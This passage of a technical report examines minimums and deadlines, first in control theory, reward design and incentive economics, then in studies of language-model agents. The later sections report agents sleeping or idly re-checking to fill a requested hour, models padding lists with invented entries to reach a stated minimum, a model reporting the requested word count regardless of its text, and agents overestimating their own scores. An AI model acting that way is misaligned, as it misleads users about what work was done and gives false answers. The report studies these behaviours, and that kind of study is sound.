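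These plans protect against starting early but not against starting late. The paper calls this "right" time robustness. A later paper by the same researchers, *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023), calls it "left", as this report does. The researchers consider a robot that must reach region A between steps 10 and 14 and region B between steps 19 and 23. They compare plans that maximise tolerance in one direction with a plan that maximises a combined measure, which allows some conditions to shift earlier while others shift later.

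| What the plan maximises | Steps early it tolerates | Steps late it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of earliness | 10 | 0 |
| Tolerance of lateness | 3 | 6 |
| The combined measure | 6 | 4 |

The first plan fails if the robot is one step late. The combined measure avoids this, but the solver took about 12 seconds to maximise it, compared with 3 and 5 seconds for the one-directional measures.

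Time robustness can also fail to reward finishing part of the work early. Buyukkocak and Aksaray point out that the stage with the lowest score determines the total. Suppose two parcels are due by step 20, and one can't arrive before step 18. The score is then at most 2, so the robot gains nothing by delivering the other parcel before step 18.

### Learning to leave a margin

The controllers above need a model of the system. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) train agents without one in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*. One of their objectives is to maximise the probability that a trace tolerates a delay of at least δ steps. For a single delivery, this is equivalent to setting an earlier deadline. Requiring F≤20 delivered to survive a two-step delay is the same as requiring F≤18 delivered, so a robot could still leave the delivery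 until step 18.

In one task, a simulated warehouse robot on a 6×6 grid had 14 steps to reach a storage area and stay there for two steps. After 10,000 training runs, it succeeded in 96.7% of 1,000 test runs and had the required two-step tolerance in 96.3%. In a harder task on a 4×4 grid, the robot had to visit each of two loading stations at least once in every three steps. It succeeded in 64.8% of runs and had the required one-step tolerance in 55.0%.

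A second objective, which maximises the worst spatial robustness under any delay up to δ, gave similar success rates and drew the robot to the centre of the storage area. The researchers did not train a comparison agent without a reward for time robustness, so the results don't show how much of the tolerance came from that reward.

In the storage task, the robot took the shortest route and then stayed until the end of the run. The reward can explain this without appeal to the value of tolerance. The agent receives a very large reward at every step when its recent history meets the condition with the required tolerance, so it collects more rewards by arriving sooner.

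This reward can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose one route is certain to produce one rewarded step, while another has an even chance of producing twelve or none. The second route has about six times the expected reward, although the first is certain to succeed. Increasing the reward per step does not change this comparison, although Wang and colleagues state that their reward leads to the right policy as that amount grows.

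Rewarding the margin directly can also encourage risk. In the earlier example, the robot chooses between stairs that take two steps but work only 70% of the time and a reliable ramp that takes eight. With a deadline of 20 steps, the stairs leave a margin of 18 and the ramp leaves 12. If the reward equals the margin and a failed run earns 0, the stairs are worth 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 on average, compared with 12 for the ramp, so the robot takes the stairs.

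Adding a small bonus to the pass/fail reward avoids this. If the robot earns 1 for meeting the deadline and 0.02 for each step of margin, the ramp is worth 1.24 and the stairs 0.95. The bonus still gives the robot a reason to leave the dock at once. The robot would prefer the stairs only if the bonus exceeded 0.5 per step.

### Charging for the wait

When requests keep coming, the designer can penalize the robot for the time people wait. *Optimal Strategy Synthesis for Request-Response Games* (Horn, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) studies this as a game between a system and its environment, which take turns moving through a finite set of positions. Reaching some positions makes a request, and reaching others answers one. The system wins if it answers every request, however long that takes.

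The waiting time is 0 when no request is open. It rises to 1 when a request arrives and by 1 at each further step until the answer. A penalty function f turns each waiting time into a cost, and the value of a run is the long-run average

(f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)) / n,

where wₜ is the waiting time at step t and n grows without limit. If there are several types of request, the costs add up. A strategy is as good as its worst run.

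Suppose a request arrives every 20 steps and the penalty at each step is f(w) = w, where w is the number of steps the request has waited. A robot that answers each request after 4 steps has a penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 per request, or 0.5 per step. If it takes 10 steps, the penalty is 55 per request, or 2.75 per step. Both robots satisfy bounded response with a limit of 10, so only the average penalty distinguishes them. A robot that leaves a request open forever has an infinite average penalty.

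Horn and colleagues prove that if the system can win, it has an optimal winning strategy that uses finite memory, and that an algorithm can compute this strategy. They show that a strategy with a low average cost can be modified to keep every wait below a fixed bound without raising that cost, which leaves a finite number of waiting times to consider.

Any winning strategy with finite memory already limits every wait. With n positions and s memory states, no wait can exceed n × s steps, because a longer one would contain a loop that the environment could repeat forever. With 50 positions and 4 memory states, the limit is 200 steps. But in one family of games with k types of request, every winning strategy can take more than 2^k steps to answer a request.

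The theorem requires the penalty per step to keep rising while a request stays open. Horn and colleagues give a game with a flat penalty of 1 per step, in which the system must keep going round two loops, one with a higher penalty than the other. The system can always lower its average penalty by making more trips round the low-penalty loop between visits to the high-penalty one. It has an incentive to make those visits ever rarer, so no finite-memory strategy is optimal.

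Even with a rising penalty, a finite delay at the start doesn't change the long-run average. A robot can leave its first request open for a billion steps, answer every later request promptly, and have the same average as a robot that was prompt throughout. Before the first delivery, delivering now and waiting one more step therefore tie, as they did at the dock. Long waits can also have little effect on the average if they are rare. With f(w) = w, one wait of 100 steps in every 100,000 adds about 0.05. A designer can deal with both problems by keeping a deadline for each request and using the average cost to choose among the strategies that meet it.

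### Cheaper starts and dearer delays

A designer can also change the penalty an agent receives for working. In their labour-game experiments, Schiavone and colleagues cut the penalty for each agent's first unit of work by 90%. For the least capable agent, this lowered it from half the penalty for failing to a twentieth. The two weaker agents went from doing less than one unit per game to about one each.

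The discount spread the work more evenly, but it was the same at every step, so the agents still tended to finish at the last moment. A discount can also move work to agents who are bad at it. If the penalties represent real effort, and the penalty for failing is 1, a unit takes the weakest agent 0.5 in effort, when one of the capable agents could have done it with 0.08.

Penalties for delay affect timing more directly. In *Incentives for Procrastinators* (1999), Rabin and O'Donoghue study a principal who relies on an agent to do a task and loses something with each delay. The task's burden on the agent varies at random, so waiting until it is lighter is sometimes efficient. If only the agent knows how burdensome the task is, the principal can get an efficient result from an agent that sticks to its plans, but often not from a procrastinator. The best incentives for procrastinators typically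 punish delay more heavily as time passes.

A rising penalty can get an agent to do a task that it would postpone forever under a constant penalty. Suppose the task takes effort worth 10, the agent counts anything after today at 80% of its value, and whenever it delays, it expects to do the task the next day. With a penalty of 1 for each day of delay, the burden of doing the task is 10 today but seems to be only 0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8 tomorrow, so the agent delays every day and never does the task. If the penalty is 1 for the first day of delay, 2 for the second and 3 for the third, the agent does the task on the third day, because the burden of delaying again would seem to be 0.8 × (10 + 3) = 10.4.

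A high flat penalty would also get the task done, but the principal may not know how high it has to be. If the task might take effort worth 50, the penalty has to be above 12.5. Suppose the principal sets it at 13, and the task would take effort worth 18 today but only 10 tomorrow. The agent does it today, because waiting seems worse, at 0.8 × (10 + 13) = 18.4. If a day's delay harms the principal by only 1, it would have been better to wait. A penalty that starts low allows such a delay and still rises high enough later to get the task done.

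This argument applies to agents that keep revising their plans. A learning agent with an ordinary constant discount factor doesn't have this inconsistency, so the result doesn't justify a rising penalty for it. A rising penalty also punishes a robot for a delay it didn't cause, such as being blocked by a trolley. If breaking down ends the run, the penalty also makes breaking down more attractive.

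### A higher minimum or a bonus

A designer who wants more than five parcels delivered can raise the minimum to eight or add a bonus for each parcel beyond five. Raising the minimum makes the robot more likely to lose the whole reward. If the robot makes one attempt in each of ten steps, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, it makes at least five deliveries 99% of the time but at least eight only 68% of the time. With a bonus, a robot that makes seven deliveries still gets the reward for meeting the minimum of five.

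A constant bonus is difficult to set when every attempt succeeds. If each delivery carries a penalty of 0.05 and the bonus is 0.04, the robot stops at five parcels. If the bonus is 0.06, it keeps delivering until time runs out. Only a limit on the number of parcels that earn a bonus makes it stop between those two points.

The larger problem is that the robot may be able to trade quality for speed. Suppose it has 20 steps and can make two kinds of delivery, both of which count. A careful delivery takes four steps, and the parcel always arrives intact. A rushed one takes one step, and the parcel arrives intact one time in ten. The robot earns 1 for meeting the minimum and 0.05 for each intact parcel. In the last two rows of the table, it also earns 0.1 for each delivery beyond the minimum.

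| Rule | The robot's best plan | Average number of intact parcels |
|---|---|---|
| At least five | 5 careful deliveries | 5 |
| At least eight | 4 careful, 4 rushed | 4.4 |
| At least five, with a bonus for up to three more | 4 careful, 4 rushed | 4.4 |
| At least five, with a bonus for every further one | 20 rushed deliveries | 2 |

With the uncapped bonus, the robot earns 1 for the minimum, 1.5 in bonuses and an average of 0.1 for intact parcels, or 2.6 in total. Five careful deliveries would earn it 1.25. The designer gets four times as many deliveries but fewer than half as many usable parcels. An uncapped bonus also rewards the robot for splitting a box into smaller parcels, while a plain minimum stops rewarding this after five deliveries.

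Counting only intact parcels would fix this example if the sensor could recognise them. But the bonus would still reward the robot for sacrificing whatever the sensor missed. Schiavone and colleagues make a related point, that cleaning robots rewarded for labour itself would work inefficiently and often leave the task unfinished.

### The case for a plain bound

A plain bound is easier to check. By step 100, a monitor can determine whether there have been at least five deliveries, but it cannot determine a long-run average waiting cost from any finite log, because later steps can still change the average by any amount.

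A plain bound can also be much easier to plan for. In Rodionova and colleagues' surveillance task, the solver took about 50 seconds to find the plan with the greatest tolerance, but only one or two seconds to find a plan with a fixed tolerance of one or five steps. For request-response games, finding any winning strategy takes exponential time in the worst case, while Horn and colleagues' algorithm for finding the best one takes doubly exponential time.

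The principal may also want exactly what the specification requires. Someone who orders five chairs for a meeting has no use for eight, and chairs that arrive a day early may block a corridor. A robot that stops at five leaves the lift free and saves its battery. Rewarding earliness or surplus here encourages the robot to do things that nobody wants.

If the principal is only worried about last-minute problems, an earlier deadline is enough. A designer who needs the parcels by step 20 can require them by step 15. This leaves five steps for delays, and the check stays as simple as before.

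## What language-model agents do with minimums and deadlines

A language-model agent, such as a coding assistant that runs programs and edits files, usually gets its minimums and deadlines as sentences in a prompt. No automaton counts down for it, and it receives no reward during the run. Its developer may have rewarded it for following such sentences in training, but outsiders seldom know how. Researchers therefore can't firmly predict what these agents will do from the theory of minimal and late work, and have to measure it.

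### Asked to work for a full hour

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The tasks range from exam questions to programming, office work on a computer and small research projects. Each prompt ended with an instruction to work for a full N minutes (or hours) and to complete the task as well as possible in that time. Each agent attempted each task three times from a fresh start, with a different N each time. The three values of N were typically a factor of four apart, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. The agents could check the time and stop whenever they liked, while a timer they couldn't see recorded how long they took.

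An agent here means a model plus its harness, the program that connects the model to files and tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the harness Codex, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Stopped earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Stopped later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
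| Typical factor by which the runtime missed the request | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Growth in runtime when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

"A full hour" can also mean at least an hour, so an agent that works for 70 minutes satisfies the request. Under that reading, with the same 5% allowance for stopping early, Astra met the request in 97% of runs, Sol in 87% and Fable in 45%. About two thirds of Astra's successful runs stopped within 5% of the requested time, compared with 45% of Sol's and 9% of Fable's.

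Astra therefore treats the number as a target. When asked to spend 20 minutes on each of 18 exam questions, it stopped between 20.1 and 20.5 minutes every time. When it missed, it usually ran slightly over, and the misses were mostly on the shortest requests. For a 75-second request, the 5% margin is less than four seconds, which a single slow step can use up.

Fable mostly works for as long as the task needs, regardless of the time requested. It ran over the shortest time requested for each task in 79% of cases, and stopped before the longest in 89%, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time. The request has more effect on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve. On those tasks, a request 16 times longer made Fable run about 8 times longer, compared with 1.6 times on the rest. It still often stopped early. On one optimisation problem,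 it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

Some of Fable's overruns have a simpler cause. It often thinks before it checks the clock, then counts from that first check. In one run with a requested time of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

Most of the difference between the two agents comes from the models rather than the harnesses. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. Fable remained almost as unresponsive to the request as before. Astra still adjusted its runtime to the request, but it was on time in only 27% of runs, down from 61%, and late in the rest. Part of that drop may be due to the swapped runs using a different provider.

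### On time without working

An agent can run until its deadline without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of runs that ended on time, leaving out the exam questions. They counted an agent as working if the result changed in the last fifth of the time or if a necessary program was still running. Astra was working in 11 of 49 runs. In 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command until time was up. Sol slept in 3 of 13 runs. Fable was working in all four of its runs.

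In a wider sample of 158 Astra runs, which included exam questions, 14 runs (9%) contained explicit sleep commands and 74 (47%) contained re-checking. Agents can also wait in less visible ways. On one exam question, Fable had its answer about 20 seconds into the requested 75 seconds, then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

Time spent is a poor measure of work because it tracks the agent's input rather than the result for the user. A delivery robot instructed to stay on duty until step 100 can comply by sleeping in its dock, and if it is penalized at all for effort, that is its best option. Setting a minimum number of deliveries would at least require the robot to make them.

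An agent that sleeps isn't necessarily shirking. If it was told to work for an hour and finishes in ten minutes, it can stop early and break the instruction, or wait and follow its letter. Telling the user that the work is done would be more useful. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko recommend that evaluators measure how candid agents are about this, and they caution that neither sleeping nor stopping early is evidence that an agent is trying to evade a monitor.

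Re-checking is harder to classify. A second run of the tests may find an error, and a user who asked for a full hour may have wanted such checks. But under the study's rule, a check that finds nothing doesn't count as working because it leaves the result unchanged, even if the user is glad of the reassurance.

Checking also matters because agents can't reliably tell when they have finished. In preliminary studies, two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had to rebuild programs from scratch and then estimate their own scores. Both overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points on average. Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. An agent this confident may stop before fixing its errors.

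More time usually did not improve the results. When asked to work for a task's longest duration rather than its shortest, which was usually one sixteenth as long, agents scored the same on 62% to 64% of tasks and higher on only 23% to 25%. This is partly because about half of the tasks are pass/fail, so an agent that passes at the short duration cannot score higher at the long one. Astra answered 96% of the questions in one science exam correctly across all three durations. Where there was room to improve, stopping early could lower the score substantially. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

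Each agent ran each task only once per duration, so some of the differences on individual tasks are due to chance. The transcript samples are small and come mostly from three benchmarks. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. The study also used only one wording, and "a full hour" encourages an agent to aim for exactly an hour, while "at least an hour" might not.

### At least 8,192 words

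Researchers began testing minimum lengths before minimum working times. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese. They set each task at ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or Chinese characters), and used three instructions for each length: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". They scored each answer out of 100, based on how far its length was from satisfying the instruction.

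Under "at least" instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 63 to 97, and six models scored above 90. Exact lengths were much harder, and only three models reached 60. A high score under "at least" means only that a model reached the minimum or came close. Responses of 1,025 and 3,000 words could both satisfy a minimum of 1,024, so the score can't be used to tell whether models aim for the minimum.

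In a separate test of long requests, the researchers asked for at least 32,768 words, or about as much as a model could produce if its limit was lower. Only seven of the 26 models consistently reached the required length even in the longest 10% of their answers, and only two did in the longest 25%. Most of the models that failed stopped far below the maximum output their makers advertised, so a hard limit on length doesn't explain the shortfall.

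Some models refused the task or ended the text early. These responses, which Zhang and colleagues call "lazy strategies", became much more common when the requested length exceeded 4,096 words, and at 8,192 they made up more than 10% of answers on average. The researchers also found refusals in a base model, one without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the habit comes at least partly from the text that models learn to imitate, even though it looks like an attempt to save effort.

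Models also had trouble counting. When the researchers asked them to add a word count to their answers, they typically wrote too much for requests for short texts and underestimated the length, but wrote too little for requests for long texts and overestimated it. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported whatever number the instruction had asked for, even when its text was a different length, so a designer who relied on that report would never detect a missed minimum.

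These models are now old, but similar failures appear in newer work on open-weight models (models that anyone can download). One task in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) required a text of 500 sections, 100 of which had to meet an extra condition. No model delivered more than 40 of the 100. Two, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, produced fewer correct sections in a text of 500 sections than in one of 200. Inability explains these results better than a tendency to save effort, which would account for stopping at 100 but not at 40, where the model fails the task after doing much of the work.

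### Does the number pull the output down?

To test whether a model aims for a minimum, a researcher has to set a minimum that the model can easily exceed. For example, when a prompt asks for at least 200 words, a model that would normally write 300 should shorten its answer if it aims for the minimum.

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) found no such effect in OpenAI's o4-mini. A minimum near or below the model's usual length often left the length unchanged, and the model wrote more only when the minimum was far higher. Similarly, a quota doesn't change the output of a robot that already delivers more than the quota for other reasons.

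A study of photo critiques supports the same conclusion. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for critiques of 50 to 150 words. The models averaged between 101 and 151 words, far above the minimum, while people on the same forum averaged 54. When the researchers asked for 30 to 60 words, the largest open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, averaged about 48. A hard output limit of roughly 150 words may partly explain the highest averages in the first test. Some individual answers may have stopped at the minimum, but the averages show that these models don't usually do so.

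A minimum has a much stronger effect when the model can't honestly reach it. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents, such as emails, receipts and job advertisements. The models had to list every item of a given kind, such as the requests in an email, and each document contained between zero and six. A schema, which is a machine-readable template that can include a minimum number of entries, described the format of the list. In the main comparison, the schema set a minimum of three or five, the document contained fewer items than that, and nothing forced the model to comply.

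The share of lists longer than the true number of items rose from 34.5% without a minimum to 55.4% with one. Given an email with one request and a minimum of three, one model listed the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off. Most of the extra entries, like these, were text from the document, so checking that every entry appears in the source would catch only about half of them.

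The controls link this padding to the minimum. The minimum added no entries when the document already held enough items, and stating a maximum instead barely changed how often lists ran too long. For documents with at most two items, raising the minimum from three to five added an average of 0.61 entries. A model that always met the minimum would have added two, so the models often ignored it. Compared with no minimum, a stated minimum lengthened the lists of six of the eight models, by averages ranging from 0.26 entries (Olmo 3.1 32B) to 1.68 (Gemma 4 31B). The two smallest models showed no clear increase.

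Barali and Paudel also tried several remedies. Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but the models then missed more of the true items. When the software forced the model to meet the minimum, 90.1% of lists contained padding, and letting the model write "N/A" reduced this only to 51.0%. Rejecting a short list and sending the error message back to the model worked worst, raising the share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B.

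So a minimum can lead a model to reach the number even when doing so makes its answer false. None of these studies found a model stopping at the minimum when it could truthfully have exceeded it, and none counted the tests a coding agent writes when a user asks for at least twenty.

Models can miss even a count of one for reasons unrelated to effort. In one experiment in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied 77.4% of the time when the instruction was phrased positively and 44.3% when it was phrased in terms of what to avoid. In most of the additional failures, the model left the keyword out. Including one word takes almost no effort, so these models seem to have misread the instruction.

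### Negotiating against the clock

A deadline requires the agent to finish before the time is up instead of filling it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model, one playing the manager and the other the candidate, negotiate salary, holidays and other terms of a job contract. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. In one condition, the agents learned the total time at the start. In another, they also saw the seconds left at every turn.

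Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) without the countdown and in 97 of 300 (32%) with it. The offers were worth about the same in both conditions, but the odds that an agent accepted an offer of a given value were more than six times as high with the countdown.

The agents could negotiate well enough, since they reached a deal at least 98% of the time when they had a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit. Under the time limit, a countdown helped, but a short reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching, with no number in it, produced even more deals. So the agents needed a prompt to act on the deadline as well as information about it.

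The agents could also have estimated the time themselves, because their instructions gave the speaking rate and they could see every earlier message. In a follow-up test, the researchers told them to make this estimate before each move. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| What the agents were given | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline stated once | 1.7% | 43.3% | 16.3% |
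| Instruction to track the time | 35.7% | 55.7% | 14.3% |
| Time left shown at each turn | 23.7% | 70.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could evidently keep track of time well enough but didn't do so unless told. GPT-4.1 gained less from tracking the time itself than from seeing the countdown, and GPT-5-mini gained nothing. Some other models were too slow. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B produced about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of it before each message, which left time for only a few turns. Its deal rate was 0% without the countdown and 3% with it.

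Most of these agents appear not to have followed the clock, which they would have needed to do to time a last-second concession. It is therefore unlikely that they were holding out for better terms until just before the deadline, as human negotiators often do, and misjudged the moment. If they had been holding out on purpose, a countdown would have helped them both to hold out longer and to concede in time, and a vague reminder of the deadline would not be expected to work better than the countdown.

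The countdown made a statistically clear difference in only five of the ten model configurations tested, and some of the others hardly ever reached a deal under any condition. In a second, harder negotiation, the countdown raised the deal rate from 0% to 3–5% at the longer deadlines. The models are also older than those in AgentTime, and Sehgal and colleagues did not test people under the same conditions.

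### A reward for using up the time

Developers can also train a model to meet deadlines. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, did this with Qwen3-8B, using reasoning problems, text adventure games and machine-learning tasks. They first trained it on examples of answers that fit a time budget and then used reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a late answer earned 0 and a wrong but punctual one earned a small fixed reward. A correct, punctual answer earned that reward, a further reward for being correct, and a bonus proportional to

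sin(π/2 × t/T),

where t is the time used and T is the time allowed.

The bonus for a correct answer grows with the time used, so it rewards the model for finishing close to the deadline. A correct answer halfway through the budget earns 71% of the bonus, and one at nine tenths earns 99%. Using the last tenth adds only 1% of the bonus but risks the whole reward, so a model that can't predict its finishing time exactly does best to leave a small margin. Ma and colleagues wanted the model to use extra time for extra thought, but a model that found its answer early and waited would earn the same bonus.

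To test whether the model could speed up, the researchers gave it three quarters of the time it would normally take. The table shows how often different versions of Qwen3-8B finished within that limit on three sets of problems: AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (easier mathematics).

| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
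| Examples only | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Examples, then the time-based reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The time-based reward improved results slightly on AIME and GPQA and not at all on MATH, and the gain on AIME is two problems if the test had the usual 30. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not take time into account, undid much of the improvement from the examples. The fully trained model still missed the deadline on nearly half of the problems.

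The trained model checked the time on every problem under the short limit and reasoned for longer when it had a larger budget, while the original Qwen models barely changed the length of their reasoning. But it did not always use all its time. In one published example, it had 5.31 seconds for a simple geometry problem, wrote that plenty of time remained, and answered after 1.36 seconds. One example is weak evidence about the average, but it shows that rewarding late finishes doesn't reliably produce them.

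### When the best answers come late

Missed deadlines can do more damage than you would expect from the number of late answers. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) simulated an automated laboratory in which a model had to accept or reject a sample. If the answer was late, the laboratory rejected the sample automatically, so an answer was worth something only if it improved on rejection. Accepting a good sample earned about 1 point, accepting a bad one lost about 1, and rejecting earned roughly 0.

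Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 made each of 1,200 decisions twice, once in a fast mode that answers directly and once in a mode that thinks first. In the thinking mode, a 2.1-second deadline would have let through 45% of the answers but only about 14% of their total value, because the answers that met it were worth 0.05 points each on average, while the late ones were worth 0.25.

The model used extra thinking mainly on cases where it helped. Of the answers that met the deadline, 96% involved no thinking. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking were worth 0.53 points on average, and none met the deadline.

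A designer choosing a deadline can estimate the value it will deliver by multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of an answer, but only if late and punctual answers are worth the same. Here, with comparable decisions grouped together, that method predicted about twice the value that the thinking mode delivered. The error was similar in a repeat with 300 new decisions, although the repeat didn't confirm which of the two modes was better overall. The error also depends on what happens after a missed deadline. If the laboratory accepted samples by default, the same method would underestimate the advantage of thinking at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

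These late answers missed deadlines that the models had not been given. The prompt allowed 60 seconds, and the researchers applied the shorter deadlines afterwards to the recorded arrival times. In a later check with Haiku and a larger model, Opus, they stated the real deadline in the prompt. The estimated change in value was at most 0.02 points per decision, although the data couldn't rule out a change of almost 0.05.

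An agent can also miss a deadline because its processor is handling other requests. In another experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor with a deadline of 45 seconds. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56, the share of answers in thinking mode that met the deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The answers were only slightly longer, but the processor generated each one at about half the speed.

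A system can request a fast answer and a thinking answer together, and use the fast one if the thinking one is late. In a replay of recorded answers, this gained slightly more than the better of the two modes alone, but cost 1.78 times as much as the thinking mode. A live test was inconclusive. The study used only invented decisions that a short calculation could make perfectly, so it can't show how much value a real laboratory would lose.

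### Late by choice

An agent finishes late by choice only if it knows how much time is left, could finish sooner, and waits anyway. Astra came closest when it slept until the hour was up, but it did so because its user had asked it to work for the full hour. The negotiating agents managed their time too poorly to plan a late finish, and many of the models in *Timely Machine* could not finish sooner.

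These agents also have little reason to delay. In the labour games, an agent had a reason to wait because somebody else might do its work first. A single language-model agent working on a user's request has no colleague to wait for, and it saves nothing by working later. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran all 222 tasks without a requested time, the agents didn't postpone the work. The median runtime was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

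A direct test would give agents a clock, tell them to finish within N minutes, where N is much more than they need, and check whether they finish later when N is larger. AgentTime comes close to this, but it tells agents to use all the available time.

To start at the last moment, an agent would also have to know how long the task takes. Agents can estimate how long a finished run took fairly well if they can see timestamps and similar clues. Sol's estimates were typically off by 7% with those clues and by a factor of more than five without them. Agents are worse at predicting their own runtimes. The three agents' estimates before starting a task were typically off by factors of 2.6 (Fable), 2.9 (Astra) and 3.8 (Sol).

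Most of these forecasts were too high, which would give an agent that started late some protection. But about a third of Astra's were too low, so it would have finished those tasks late if it had allowed only the forecast time before each deadline.
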